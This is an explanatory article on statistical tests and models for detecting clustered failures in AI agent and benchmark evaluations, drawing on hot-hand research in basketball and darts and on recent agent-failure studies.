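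Observational results can look just as striking. GPT-4's edits with the coding agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. This gap could appear even if failed edits don't cause later failures, because some files are harder to edit than others.

Wang and colleagues cite research on predicting agent failures, in which predictors can score well when most of the comparisons are between runs of different tasks. But when the comparison is between attempts at the same task, predictions made early in a run barely separate those that will fail from those that will succeed. This suggests that task difficulty accounts for a good part of the association between early behavior and later failure.

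In their own study of how errors persist, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the complete logs of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its first error. The median error came 18 percent of the way through the run. In 74 of the runs, the agents held on to the error and built on it. The log contained evidence against the error in 68 runs, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven.

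This is a plausible account of how one mistake can spoil a run, although Wang and colleagues haven't yet checked Claude's annotations against human ones. They read only failed runs, so we can't tell how much an early error raises the risk of failure. Agents may make just as many early errors in successful runs and then correct them.

The same problem affects an estimate by Sinha and colleagues, who read explanations of agent failures on three benchmarks. They judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

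### Does the risk of failure change during a run?

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If the hazard at step *t* is *h*(*t*), the chance of completing *N* steps is

P(no failure in *N* steps) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*N*))

The simplest possibility is that the hazard never changes. The philosopher Toby Ord explored this possibility in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human.

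With a constant hazard, an agent's success rate declines exponentially with task length, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that are ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks and half the time on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise.

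He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, which have an extra parameter. He did no formal test and calls the result only suggestive.

A constant hazard means that an agent's risk of failing in the next minute does not depend on its progress so far, but this independence applies only before the first failure. Suppose that in the constructed record the failure rate after a pass is always 7.8 percent, however many passes came before. The hazard is then constant, and the chance of 20 more passes after a pass is 20 percent, compared with 12 percent if every item failed independently at the overall rate of 10 percent. But the failure rate after a failure is still 30 percent. A half-life model could therefore fit perfectly even if failures came in streaks.

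METR's success rates don't show when an agent went wrong. Ord infers the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, so a difference between those tasks can look like a change in risk during a run.

A re-analysis of METR's data in January 2026 let the hazard vary by fitting a Weibull curve:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, generally between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve fit better than METR's type of curve for seven models and worse for seven others, so the data barely distinguish the two curves.

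It would be natural to conclude that agents become more reliable as they go along. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same result even if no task has a falling hazard. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2 percent risk of failure at every step and the other half 18 percent:

| Steps completed without failure | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
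| 5 | 29% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 3% | 2.4% |

The risk falls because most runs on hard tasks have already ended. A Weibull curve that matches this mixture's survival rates at steps 5 and 20 has a *k* of 0.62, within the range for the leading models.

In Forethought's paper, the human success rate was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20 percent on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would be only 0.4 percent at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but he halves the success rate each time task length doubles, when he should square it.) Ord suggests that humans may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

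Correcting mistakes lowers the hazard but doesn't necessarily make it fall over time. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a 3 percent chance of making an error at each step, after which the error has a 5 percent chance per step of becoming fatal. If the agent never corrects errors, it has about an 11 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance per step of correcting one, its chance of surviving rises to about 60 percent. But in both cases the hazard starts at zero, because the agent begins without an error, and then rises. The mixture of abilities explains the human curve more directly.

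Mixing also complicates Ord's conclusion. METR's tasks must vary in difficulty even when they take people equally long, and this variation pulls the combined hazard down as a task goes on. If the combined hazard is still nearly flat, the hazard within a single task may well rise, as the error rate did in the running-total experiment.

### Faults in the test equipment

Even when every item gets a fresh session, the items share a provider, a network and the program that runs the test, and a fault in any of these can cause a streak.

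Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the failed agent runs they studied ended in the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent that coordinated the others, and the test program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They searched all the logs for this error and found it in 26 of 58 runs of one system (Magentic-One) and in none of the 126 runs of another. In 25 of the 26, the printed answer remained the result. In 21 of those 25, the people who labelled the dataset had blamed a different agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

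This shows that equipment can account for a large share of recorded failures, but it doesn't show that the failures cluster in time. A content filter responds to the text of a request, so its rejections may recur on the same tasks, whereas an outage affects whatever is running at the time.

A short outage could explain the whole cluster in the constructed record. If an outage made six items in a row fail, and the other 195 failed independently at a rate of 7.2 percent, we would expect 20 failures, about six of them directly after another failure. The record has 20 failures, and six of them directly follow another.

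Unannounced model changes can produce a weaker pattern over a longer period. If the provider with two model versions switches halfway through a long test from the one that fails 5 percent of the time to the one that fails 35 percent of the time, the failure rate across the whole test will be about 31 percent after a failure and 17 percent after a pass, so ρ is about 0.14.

The order of items in the results file may not reveal such faults, because many evaluators run items in parallel. A one-minute outage can hit dozens of items that started together but are far apart in the file. Sorting the outcomes by request time would place those failures near each other. It also helps to log provider errors separately from wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues recommend for runs that the test program ended.

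An evaluator can separate the effect of context from that of item order by running the same items in the same order with and without the earlier answers in context, as long as the model version and the service stay the same. If the two runs take place on different days, a change in the service could look like an effect of context. Alternating between the two conditions throughout the test makes that much less likely.

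## How can streaks be tested for without a model of them?

If outcomes are independent and share one failure rate, every ordering of the same passes and failures is equally likely. An evaluator can therefore test for streaks without saying what might cause them, by counting something that depends on the order and working out how often a random order would give a count at least as extreme.

### Counting runs

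A run is an unbroken stretch of the same outcome. The sequence `PPFFFPFP` has five runs, two of them failures. Clustered failures form fewer runs, so a low count is a sign of streaks.

In the constructed record of 201 outcomes, six of the 20 failures directly follow another failure, which leaves 14 failure runs. The record begins and ends with a pass, so there are 15 runs of passes and 29 runs in total. With *f* failures, *s* passes and *N* outcomes, the standard runs test compares that total with its average over all orderings:

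```
expected runs = 1 + 2fs/N = 1 + 2 × 20 × 181 / 201         = 37.0
variance      = 2fs × (2fs − N) / (N² × (N − 1))           = 6.31
z             = (29 − 37.0) / √6.31                        = −3.2
```

*z* is how many standard deviations the number of runs is above or below the average. If the number of runs followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), a *z* of −3.2 or lower would have a probability of 0.0007. This probability is a *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the outcomes are independent and each is equally likely to be a failure.

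The normal distribution is only an approximation here, and the exact probability is easy to get:

P(*r* failure runs) = C(*f* − 1, *r* − 1) × C(*s* + 1, *r*) / C(*N*, *f*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. To split 20 failures into *r* runs, we choose *r* − 1 of the 19 gaps between them as cuts. We then put the runs into *r* of the 182 places before, between and after the 181 passes. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of possible orderings gives the probability of exactly *r* failure runs. The probabilities for 14 or fewer runs add up to 0.0053, more than seven times the approximate value.

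The gap is easiest to explain by counting the places where one failure directly follows another. The number of failure runs is 20 minus this count, so each number determines the other.

| Failures that directly follow a failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all orderings | 12.3% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The count can't fall below zero but can rise well above its average of 1.9, so its distribution has a long right tail. A bell curve is symmetric, so it makes high counts look rarer than they are. The error is much worse with fewer failures. Suppose five of the 201 items fail and two of them are neighbours. The approximation gives a *p*-value of 0.004, but the exact probability of at least one adjacent pair is 0.097. An evaluator who relied on the approximation would report strong evidence of streaks from a pattern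 that occurs by chance in about one record in ten.

### Lag-1 autocorrelation

Another common measure is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each outcome and the next. To calculate it, write 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and pair every outcome with its successor. The constructed record has 200 such pairs. Both outcomes are failures in 6 of them, or 3 percent, and a tenth of the outcomes on each side of the pairs are failures:

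```
autocorrelation = (0.03 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22
```

This autocorrelation equals the persistence ρ whenever a record begins and ends with the same outcome, and nearly equals it otherwise. If outcomes are independent, its standard error is about 1/√*n* for *n* pairs, which is 0.071 here, so 0.22 is 3.1 standard errors above zero.

That is almost the same as the result of the runs test, so it isn't a second piece of evidence. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) point out in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the runs test, the serial correlation test and a comparison of success rates after one success and after one failure are roughly the same test. The autocorrelation test also relies on the normal approximation, so it is as unsafe as the runs test when there are few failures.

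### The shuffle test

A shuffle test does without formulas:

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the order, such as the number of failures that directly follow a failure.
2. Calculate it for the actual record. Here it is 6.
3. Put the 201 outcomes in random order, calculate the statistic again, and repeat this 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that reach 6 or more, add one for the actual record, and divide by 10,000.

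About 53 of the 9,999 shuffles will reach 6, so the *p*-value comes out close to the exact 0.0053.

This method works with any statistic, including ones for which nobody has derived a formula, such as the longest streak or the most failures in any 50 consecutive items. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) explain in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* that if outcomes are independent with one unknown failure rate, every order of the same outcomes is equally likely, so the test has the intended rate of false alarms in records of any length. They also prove the converse, that any test with exactly the intended false alarm rate, whatever the failure rate, must be a permutation test (the general name for tests of this kind).

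In practice the test is slightly cautious because counts are whole numbers. In the constructed record, four or more adjacent pairs occur in 10.3 percent of orderings and five or more in 2.7 percent. An evaluator who wants at most 5 percent false alarms must therefore require at least five pairs, which gives a false alarm rate of 2.7 percent.

The guarantee covers one test with a statistic chosen in advance. It does not cover an evaluator who tries ten statistics and reports the best, or one who tests many models separately. With ten independent records each tested at a 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

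A small *p*-value is also not the probability that the failures are independent. Weighing independence against a rival explanation requires a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under each model.

### The bias that hid streaks in basketball

A seemingly simpler test compares the success rate after a success with the overall success rate. Miller and Sanjurjo found that this comparison is biased. Their smallest example is three flips of a fair coin. For each sequence, we take the flips that come directly after a head and calculate the proportion that are heads.

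| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The eight possible sequences of three fair coin flips are equally likely. In six of them, at least one flip follows a head, and the proportion of those flips that are heads averages 5/12 over the six sequences, not 1/2. If we pool the flips instead, 4 of the 8 that follow a head are heads. The average over sequences is lower because it gives HHH, which has two flips after a head, both heads, the same weight as HTT, which has only one, a tail.

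In a longer record, the bias arises partly because each success leaves one fewer success for the other trials. Miller and Sanjurjo show that if a sequence of *n* trials has *n*₁ successes in random order, the expected success rate after a success is (*n*₁ − 1)/(*n* − 1), and the same holds for failures. In the constructed record, a failure leaves 19 other failures among the other 200 trials, so we should expect a failure rate of 9.5 percent after a failure and 10 percent after a pass. The expected ρ is −0.005, which hardly matters for a value of 0.22.

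The bias is larger in short sequences and after longer streaks. For 100 fair coin flips, the expected difference between the success rates after a success and after a failure is −1 percentage point. It is −8 points after streaks of three and −18 points after streaks of four.

This changed how people interpreted a famous experiment. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 Cornell University players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would hit about half. The players hit 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the "hot hand", a spell in which a player is more likely to score, was an illusion, and most academics agreed for about three decades.

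But a player with a constant 50 percent chance would on average have done 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's own shooting percentage and number of shots, the same data that had seemed to refute the hot hand supported it. The average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 players for whom they could calculate a difference shot better after hits.

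A shuffle test needs no correction, because every shuffled sequence has the same length and number of hits as the real one, and therefore the same bias. The average difference over the shuffles is also −8 points, and the test measures how far the real difference lies from that average. Miller and Sanjurjo also ran this test and reached the same conclusion.

It is less clear how widespread the hot hand was in that experiment. After correcting for the number of players tested, Ritzwoller and Romano found consistent evidence against randomness for only one, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Four of their eight pooled tests were significant at the 5 percent level, but only one was when that player was excluded. The other players may still have had streaks, since the experiment was too small to detect streaks of a realistic size. An evaluator who pools several models or sessions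 should check in the same way whether one of them is responsible for the result.

The small-sample bias can also mislead anyone who tests a model in many short sessions. If an evaluator calculates ρ separately for each ten-item session and averages the results, independent outcomes give an average of about −0.11, enough to hide a true ρ of 0.1. Shuffling the outcomes within each session and averaging again gives the right value to compare with.

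Streaks can also be hard to detect because a single failure is a poor guide to whether an AI model is failing more often than usual. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) makes the same point about a player's single hit or miss in *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy*, arguing that this is partly why earlier estimates of the hot hand were too low. When the provider switches model versions halfway through a 200-item test and the failure rate jumps from 5 to 35 percent, ρ is only 0.14, about two standard errors from zero. Comparing the first half with the second would give a difference of more than five standard errors.

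Nobody knows beforehand when a switch will happen, so a good statistic is the most failures in any 50 consecutive items. A shuffle test can account for this search because it also finds the worst stretch in each shuffled record. If a failure directly raises the risk of failure on the next item, counting adjacent pairs of failures is about the best method available.

Guy Molyneux, writing on Gelman's blog, objected that even if the hot hand exists, it matters little in real games, because a large but rare effect changes results no more than a small but frequent one. Miller replied that simulations show the methods used on game data could miss a large and frequent effect. They disagree partly because players in a game choose their shots and opponents react to a player who seems hot. An evaluator has an advantage over both because she can decide which item comes next.

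Gelman also questions whether a constant probability was ever a sensible default, since players change over months and years. A constant failure rate seems at least as doubtful for benchmarks, whose items differ in difficulty. With a long enough record, a test will reject a constant rate for almost any real evaluation, so the size of ρ is more informative than the rejection itself.

### Shuffling within groups

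Sorting questions by difficulty produces a positive ρ, which an ordinary shuffle test will count as a streak. Shuffling only within groups of questions similar in topic or difficulty avoids this, because each group keeps the same positions and number of failures. Ritzwoller and Romano do the same for basketball, shuffling each player's shots separately so that differences between players aren't counted as streaks.

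Suppose that 40 items in the constructed record are hard, judging by other models' results, and that they form one block containing 15 of the 20 failures. A full shuffle gives 1.9 adjacent pairs of failures on average. Shuffling the hard items and the rest separately gives 5.4, because 15 failures always stay in the block. Nearly half of these separate shuffles have six or more pairs, so the six in the record are not unusual, and the *p*-value rises from 0.005 to almost 0.5.

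However, the test can no longer detect a bad spell that coincides with a group, such as a service fault while the hard block was running. And if the evaluator labels items hard because this model failed them, the test will treat a streak as item difficulty and miss it.

Small groups cause a related problem. If a passage has five questions and the model fails all five, there is only one way to arrange the outcomes, so the passage contributes no evidence. The test then relies only on the order of outcomes within passages the model partly failed, and there may be very few of these. The problem is much smaller when each group's questions are scattered through the whole test, because a streak of failures will then include questions from several groups.

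Shuffling, whether or not it is done within groups, cannot detect dependence that leaves all orders equally likely, such as when a coin toss decides which model version serves a whole evaluation.

### A design that separates the causes

Randomising the order of the items before the run is better than adjusting for it afterwards. This leaves context and equipment as possible causes of streaks, which the evaluator can separate by running every item in two ways.

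An evaluator can give the model 200 items in random order in one continuous session, keeping the earlier items and answers in context. When the session reaches each item, she also sends a copy of it in a fresh context. The two copies run at the same moment on the same service, so only the context differs. She records when each request starts and ends, then repeats the procedure with four new random orders, preferably on different days. This gives 1,000 outcomes in sessions and 1,000 in fresh contexts. If the context is too small for 200 items, she can use shorter sessions, provided that the shuffles stay within sessions.

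| Pattern in the results | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Both copies of certain items fail, wherever those items stand in the order | The items |
| Failures follow failures in the sessions but not among the fresh copies | The context |
| Both copies fail during the same few minutes, and those items pass in other runs | The equipment |
| Session copies fail more often late in the session, whether or not earlier answers were wrong | The length of the context |

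The evaluator tries each item ten times, which makes difficult items easy to recognise. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, only about 28 percent of such tests would contain an item that failed five or more of its ten attempts. Several items like that would be clear evidence that the failures come from the difficulty of particular questions.

A failure rate that rises steadily with session length produces a positive ρ even if earlier errors have no effect. To separate the two, the evaluator can shuffle outcomes between sessions at the same position, for example the five outcomes at position 150. This preserves the rise but breaks any link between an answer and the one before it. If the real sessions have more adjacent failures than the shuffled ones, the rise can't be the whole explanation. To show that the errors themselves cause later failures, she would have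 to insert some into the context, as Sinha and colleagues did.

The causes can also combine. If an outage leaves error messages in the session, both copies will fail at first, but only the session copies will keep failing after the service recovers. Without the request times, this would look like an effect of context alone.

A study of darts gives an idea of what a fresh start can reveal. Players throw three darts in quick succession and then wait while the opponent throws. Ötting, Langrock and colleagues (2018), in *The Hot Hand in Professional Darts*, analysed 167,492 throws and estimated how much of a player's current form carries over from one throw to the next. On a scale where 0 means none, it was 0.73 within a turn and 0.06 across the break, too small to distinguish from zero. (These figures describe an unobserved level of ability, so they are not values of ρ.)

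Ötting and colleagues also had to account for each dart's position in the turn, because players hit their target with 35.5 percent of first darts but 42.0 percent of third ones. A break in darts interrupts the player's rhythm and also lets time pass, so we can't tell which of these ended the hot spell. The design for AI models avoids this problem because the evaluator can send the fresh copy without delay.

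### How many outcomes are enough?

Because the standard error of ρ is about 1/√*n* when outcomes are independent, the number of outcomes needed to detect a given ρ is roughly

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / ρ²

*z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and *z*₂ on the power, the chance of detecting a ρ of that size. For a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. A one-sided test, which tests only for positive ρ, uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. The formula then matches the one Ritzwoller and Romano derive for success rates near 50 percent.

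| True ρ | Outcomes needed, two-sided | Outcomes needed, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 160 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 620 |
| 0.064 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 2,500 |

Halving ρ quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, so a benchmark of a few hundred items can reveal strong persistence but is likely to miss weaker persistence. A result of "no significant streaks" from 200 items is compatible with a ρ of 0.1.

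Comparing two conditions takes even more data, because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a difference of 0.1 in ρ between continuous sessions and fresh contexts, an evaluator needs about 1,600 outcomes per condition. The design with five orders of 200 items gives only 1,000, but eight orders would be enough.

The formula doesn't contain the failure rate, which makes it look as if rare failures were no harder to study. But the same relative change in risk produces a much smaller ρ when failures are rare. Suppose that a failure doubles the chance that the next item fails:

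| Overall failure rate | Rate after a failure | ρ | Outcomes needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.11 | 640 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.010 | 77,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0010 | 7.8 million |

Nearly all the evidence comes from adjacent pairs of failures. If *n* outcomes are independent, the expected number of such pairs is about *n* times the square of the failure rate, so failures that are ten times rarer make the pairs a hundred times rarer. In each row of the table, the required number of outcomes is large enough that chance alone would produce six to eight pairs.

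Even for a fixed ρ, the formula is too optimistic when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1 percent and a ρ of 0.1, the risk of failure right after another failure is almost 11 percent. But 780 outcomes will contain only about eight failures, and in 47 percent of such records no two failures will be adjacent. If exactly one pair of the eight failures is adjacent, the exact *p*-value is 0.07. An evaluator testing whether a reliable model fails in streaks will usually learn more from harder items, on which it fails often, although dependence on hard items may not carry over to easy ones.

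## How do Markov and switching models describe streaks?

A shuffle test can show that failures cluster, but estimating how long a bad spell lasts or how likely the next item is to fail requires a model of how the sequence arises. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the last outcome directly affects the next one. In a switching model, the outcomes instead depend on a shared condition that the evaluator can't observe, such as which of two model versions is answering.

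### A Markov chain on the outcomes

The Markov chain has two parameters, the failure rate after a failure and the failure rate after a pass. In the constructed record of 201 outcomes, these rates are 30 percent and 7.8 percent. Together they imply a long-run failure rate of 10 percent, which matches the overall failure rate in the record.

The chance that a run of failures continues is 0.30 at every step, so the average run has 1/(1 − 0.30) = 1.43 failures, compared with 1.11 if failures were independent at the same overall rate. The record's 20 failures form 14 runs, which is also 1.43 per run, but these averages must match because both come from the same counts. The distribution of run lengths is a better check. Under the chain, 70 percent of runs should be single failures, 21 percent pairs and 9 percent longer.

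The correlation between two outcomes *k* places apart is ρ to the power *k*. With a ρ of 0.22, it falls to 0.049 at distance two and 0.011 at distance three. The failure rate is 30 percent on the item right after a failure, 14.4 percent two items later and 11 percent three items later, when the effect has almost disappeared. Only the latest outcome affects the next one, so once the model passes an item, its earlier failures no longer raise its chance of failing the next.

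### A hidden state with its own failure rate

A provider's service doesn't recover because one answer happened to be right. A switching model allows for this by separating the condition of the system from the outcomes. Suppose the system is always in either a good state, in which 2 percent of items fail, or a bad state, in which 18 percent fail. These are the failure rates of the easy and hard items in the earlier example, but now they belong to periods of time, and any item can fall in either state. After each item, the system stays in its current state with probability 95 percent:

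```
              to good    to bad
from good       0.95      0.05
from bad        0.05      0.95
```

The transition matrix gives a 0.05 probability of switching between the good and bad states after each item, so each state lasts 1/0.05 = 20 items on average. Over a long test the system spends half its time in each state, so its overall failure rate is the average of the two states' rates, 10 percent. A typical bad spell contains only three or four failures and 16 or 17 passes. The average run of failures is 1.19 items long, hardly more than the 1.11 expected under independence, so counting runs is a poor way to detect these spells.

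### Calculating the likelihood

To fit the model, we need the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed sequence. Because the states are hidden, we must add up the probabilities of every possible path through them. The number of paths grows from eight for three items to about 3 × 10⁶⁰ for 201 items. The forward algorithm avoids listing the paths by keeping one number for each state, the joint probability of the outcomes so far and of being in that state now.

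Take the sequence fail, pass, fail, and suppose that both states are equally likely at the start:

| Step | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Item 1 fails | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0100 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.0900 |
| State may change | 0.95 × 0.0100 + 0.05 × 0.0900 = 0.0140 | 0.05 × 0.0100 + 0.95 × 0.0900 = 0.0860 |
| Item 2 passes | 0.0140 × 0.98 = 0.0137 | 0.0860 × 0.82 = 0.0705 |
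| State may change | 0.95 × 0.0137 + 0.05 × 0.0705 = 0.0166 | 0.05 × 0.0137 + 0.95 × 0.0705 = 0.0677 |
| Item 3 fails | 0.0166 × 0.02 = 0.0003 | 0.0677 × 0.18 = 0.0122 |

The likelihood is the sum of the last two numbers, 0.0125. If failures were independent and occurred 10 percent of the time, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. From the last row, the probability that the system is now in the bad state is 0.0122/0.0125, or about 97 percent.

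*How to build your latent Markov model* (Mews, Koslik and Langrock, 2024) writes the same calculation as a product of matrices, with one multiplication for the outcome and one for the possible change of state at each item. In a long record, the numbers become too small for a computer to store, so the paper rescales them at every step and adds up the logarithms. An evaluator can then try different failure rates and transition probabilities and keep those with the highest likelihood, or combine the likelihood with a prior.

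The algorithm also predicts the next outcome. For comparison, a Markov chain with the same overall failure rate and the same correlation between neighbours has a failure rate of 15.8 percent after a failure and 9.4 percent after a pass:

| Record so far | Chance that the next item fails, Markov chain | Chance that the next item fails, switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Fail, fail | 15.8% | 16.9% |
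| Fail, pass | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| Fail, then five passes | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| A very long run of passes | 9.4% | 5.7% |

In the switching model, a pass is weak evidence that a bad spell is over, because most items pass even in the bad state. For the same reason, no matter how many passes in a row the evaluator sees, the chance that the next item fails never drops below 5.7 percent, nearly three times the failure rate in the good state.

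### How fast the correlation fades

The correlation at distance *k* in a two-state switching model is

(variance of the states' failure rates) / (mean rate × (1 − mean rate)) × λ^*k*

λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the sum of the two probabilities of staying, minus 1. Here it is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. The fraction is 0.0064/0.09 = 0.071, as it was for items sorted into long blocks by difficulty, since a sorted test behaves like a hidden state that almost never changes.

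| Distance between outcomes | Markov chain fitted to the 201-item record | Switching model with rates of 2% and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.042 |
| 10 | less than 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.009 |

If each failure directly affected the next item, we would expect a strong correlation that soon disappears, whereas a weak correlation that lasts suggests a hidden state. The weak correlation can make a binomial error bar more inaccurate, because many small correlations add up. Over a long test, the variance of the failure count is 1.6 times the binomial variance under the record's Markov chain and 2.3 times under the switching model.

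Detecting a ρ of 0.064 from neighbouring pairs alone takes about 1,900 outcomes. In theory, a statistic that also counts more distant pairs, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, needs about a fifth as many. But the evaluator has to guess the rate of decay before looking at the data.

The constructed record's counts fit a Markov chain and a switching model equally well, so distinguishing the two requires comparing results more than one item apart. For example, the switching model could have a good state with a failure rate of 2.5 percent that lasts 50 items on average, and a bad state with a failure rate of 40 percent that lasts 12.5. Like the chain, it would then give a failure rate of 30 percent after a failure and 7.8 percent after a pass. Two places after a failure, however, the chain predicts a failure rate of 14 percent and the switching model 28 percent. With 20 failures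 in the record, that is about three failures compared with five or six, so even the complete order of results would probably not show which model fits better.

In a Markov chain, the correlation at distance one equals the factor by which the correlation shrinks at each further step (both are 0.22 in the record). In a switching model, the correlation at distance one is smaller than that factor, unless one state always fails and the other always passes. In that case the state and the outcome are the same, so the model is a Markov chain.

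But neither pattern proves its usual cause, because a hidden state may be brief and an error may have a lasting effect. Sinha and colleagues, for example, found that models did worse when the context contained more old mistakes.

The darts study shows how hard it can be to distinguish form that carries over between throws from a direct effect of the previous throw. In Ötting and colleagues' best model, form carries over within a turn. This model predicts that 25.0 percent of turns will have three misses, close to the actual 25.2 percent, while a model without serial dependence predicts 22.2 percent. But they didn't report a model in which only the previous throw matters, and such a model might fit about as well. They found that models with both effects were too numerically unstable to estimate reliably.

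### States that drift instead of jump

A switching model assumes that the system jumps between a few distinct conditions. Ötting and colleagues doubt that this is true of players' form and prefer a continuous state, which can take any value. In their basic version, form keeps a fixed share of its last value and receives a random push:

*s*(*t*) = φ × *s*(*t* − 1) + random change

The state, or form, raises or lowers the log-odds of success, and φ controls how much form carries over to the next attempt. The likelihood calculation divides the range of possible form into 150 narrow intervals and treats each as a separate state, so the forward algorithm works as before.

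Mews and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of model based on whether the underlying state changes gradually or jumps. In an AI evaluation, that depends on the suspected cause. A provider that alternates between two model versions produces jumps, while a context that slowly fills with old answers is more likely to produce a drift. The two kinds of model also differ in how many parameters they need. A model with *N* discrete states has *N* failure rates and *N* × (*N* − 1) free transition probabilities, or *N*² parameters in total, so going from two states to four raises the number from 4 to 16. A model with a continuous state needs only an average level, φ and the size of the random changes.

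It also matters whether the state changes with each item or with time. Mews and Ötting (2020), in *Continuous-time state-space modelling of the hot hand in basketball*, analysed 110,513 free throws, which can be seconds or many minutes apart. They let form drift continuously between throws, so it carries over less across a longer gap. They estimate that half of any departure from a player's average form disappears in about 16 minutes (uncertainty range about 6 to 43 minutes). The effect is small. For a player who normally makes 78 percent of free throws, form one standard deviation above average raises the success rate to about 84 percent.

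In an AI evaluation, request time is the natural scale if the suspected cause is a service fault, and the number of items in the session makes more sense if the suspected cause is earlier text in the context.

### Permanent breaks and direct effects

Some changes don't reverse, as when the model version with a 35 percent failure rate replaces the one with a 5 percent rate halfway through a 200-item test. A change-point model describes this better than a switching model. It divides the sequence into segments, each with its own constant failure rate, and estimates where the breaks fall. In this example, the correlation between outcomes falls only from 0.14 at distance one to 0.11 at distance 20, because most pairs of outcomes 20 items apart still come from the same half.

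A switching model reuses a few failure rates, so the evaluator can use a second bad spell to refine the estimates from the first. A change-point model can give each segment a new rate, so it can describe a series of unrelated faults but is less useful for forecasting the next one.

The autoregressive logistic model starts from the observed outcomes, like the Markov chain, and makes it easy to add other influences:

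log-odds of failure = *a* + *b* × (1 if the last item failed, otherwise 0) + *c* × (difficulty of this item)

Without the difficulty term, this model is the Markov chain in another form. For the 201-item record, *b* is 1.63, so a failure multiplies the odds of failing the next item by 5.1. If the same multiplier held at every difficulty, a failure would raise the next item's risk of failure from its usual 2 percent to 9 percent, or from 18 percent to 53 percent for a harder item.

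An evaluator can add earlier outcomes to the formula, or replace the last outcome with the share of wrong answers in the context. That would suit the running-total experiment. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues prefer a hidden state for sessions with a language model. They argue that unobserved factors may persist between tasks and that past outcomes can't fully explain these factors. This is plausible, but it assumes much of what an evaluator wants to find out. It is safer to fit both kinds of model and compare them, for example by predictive log score.

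### Problems with fitted states

The names of the states are arbitrary. If we swap all the parameters of the "good" and "bad" states, every sequence keeps the same probability. This causes trouble in Bayesian fitting, which usually draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and averages over them. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, explains that if the prior treats all states alike, the data can't determine which name belongs to which state. State 1 may then have a failure rate of 2 percent in half the draws and 18 percent in the other half, with state 2 the reverse, so both average 10 percent. Forecasts of the next outcome aren't affected, because they don't depend on the names.

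*Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) uses two remedies. The first sorts the states in every draw, for example by failure rate. The second finds the most probable draw and renames the states in all the others to match it as closely as possible. Sorting can create a gap between the estimates for identical states, so a gap is not evidence that the states differ. If two states have the same failure rate and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the higher estimate will still exceed the lower by 3.4 points on average.

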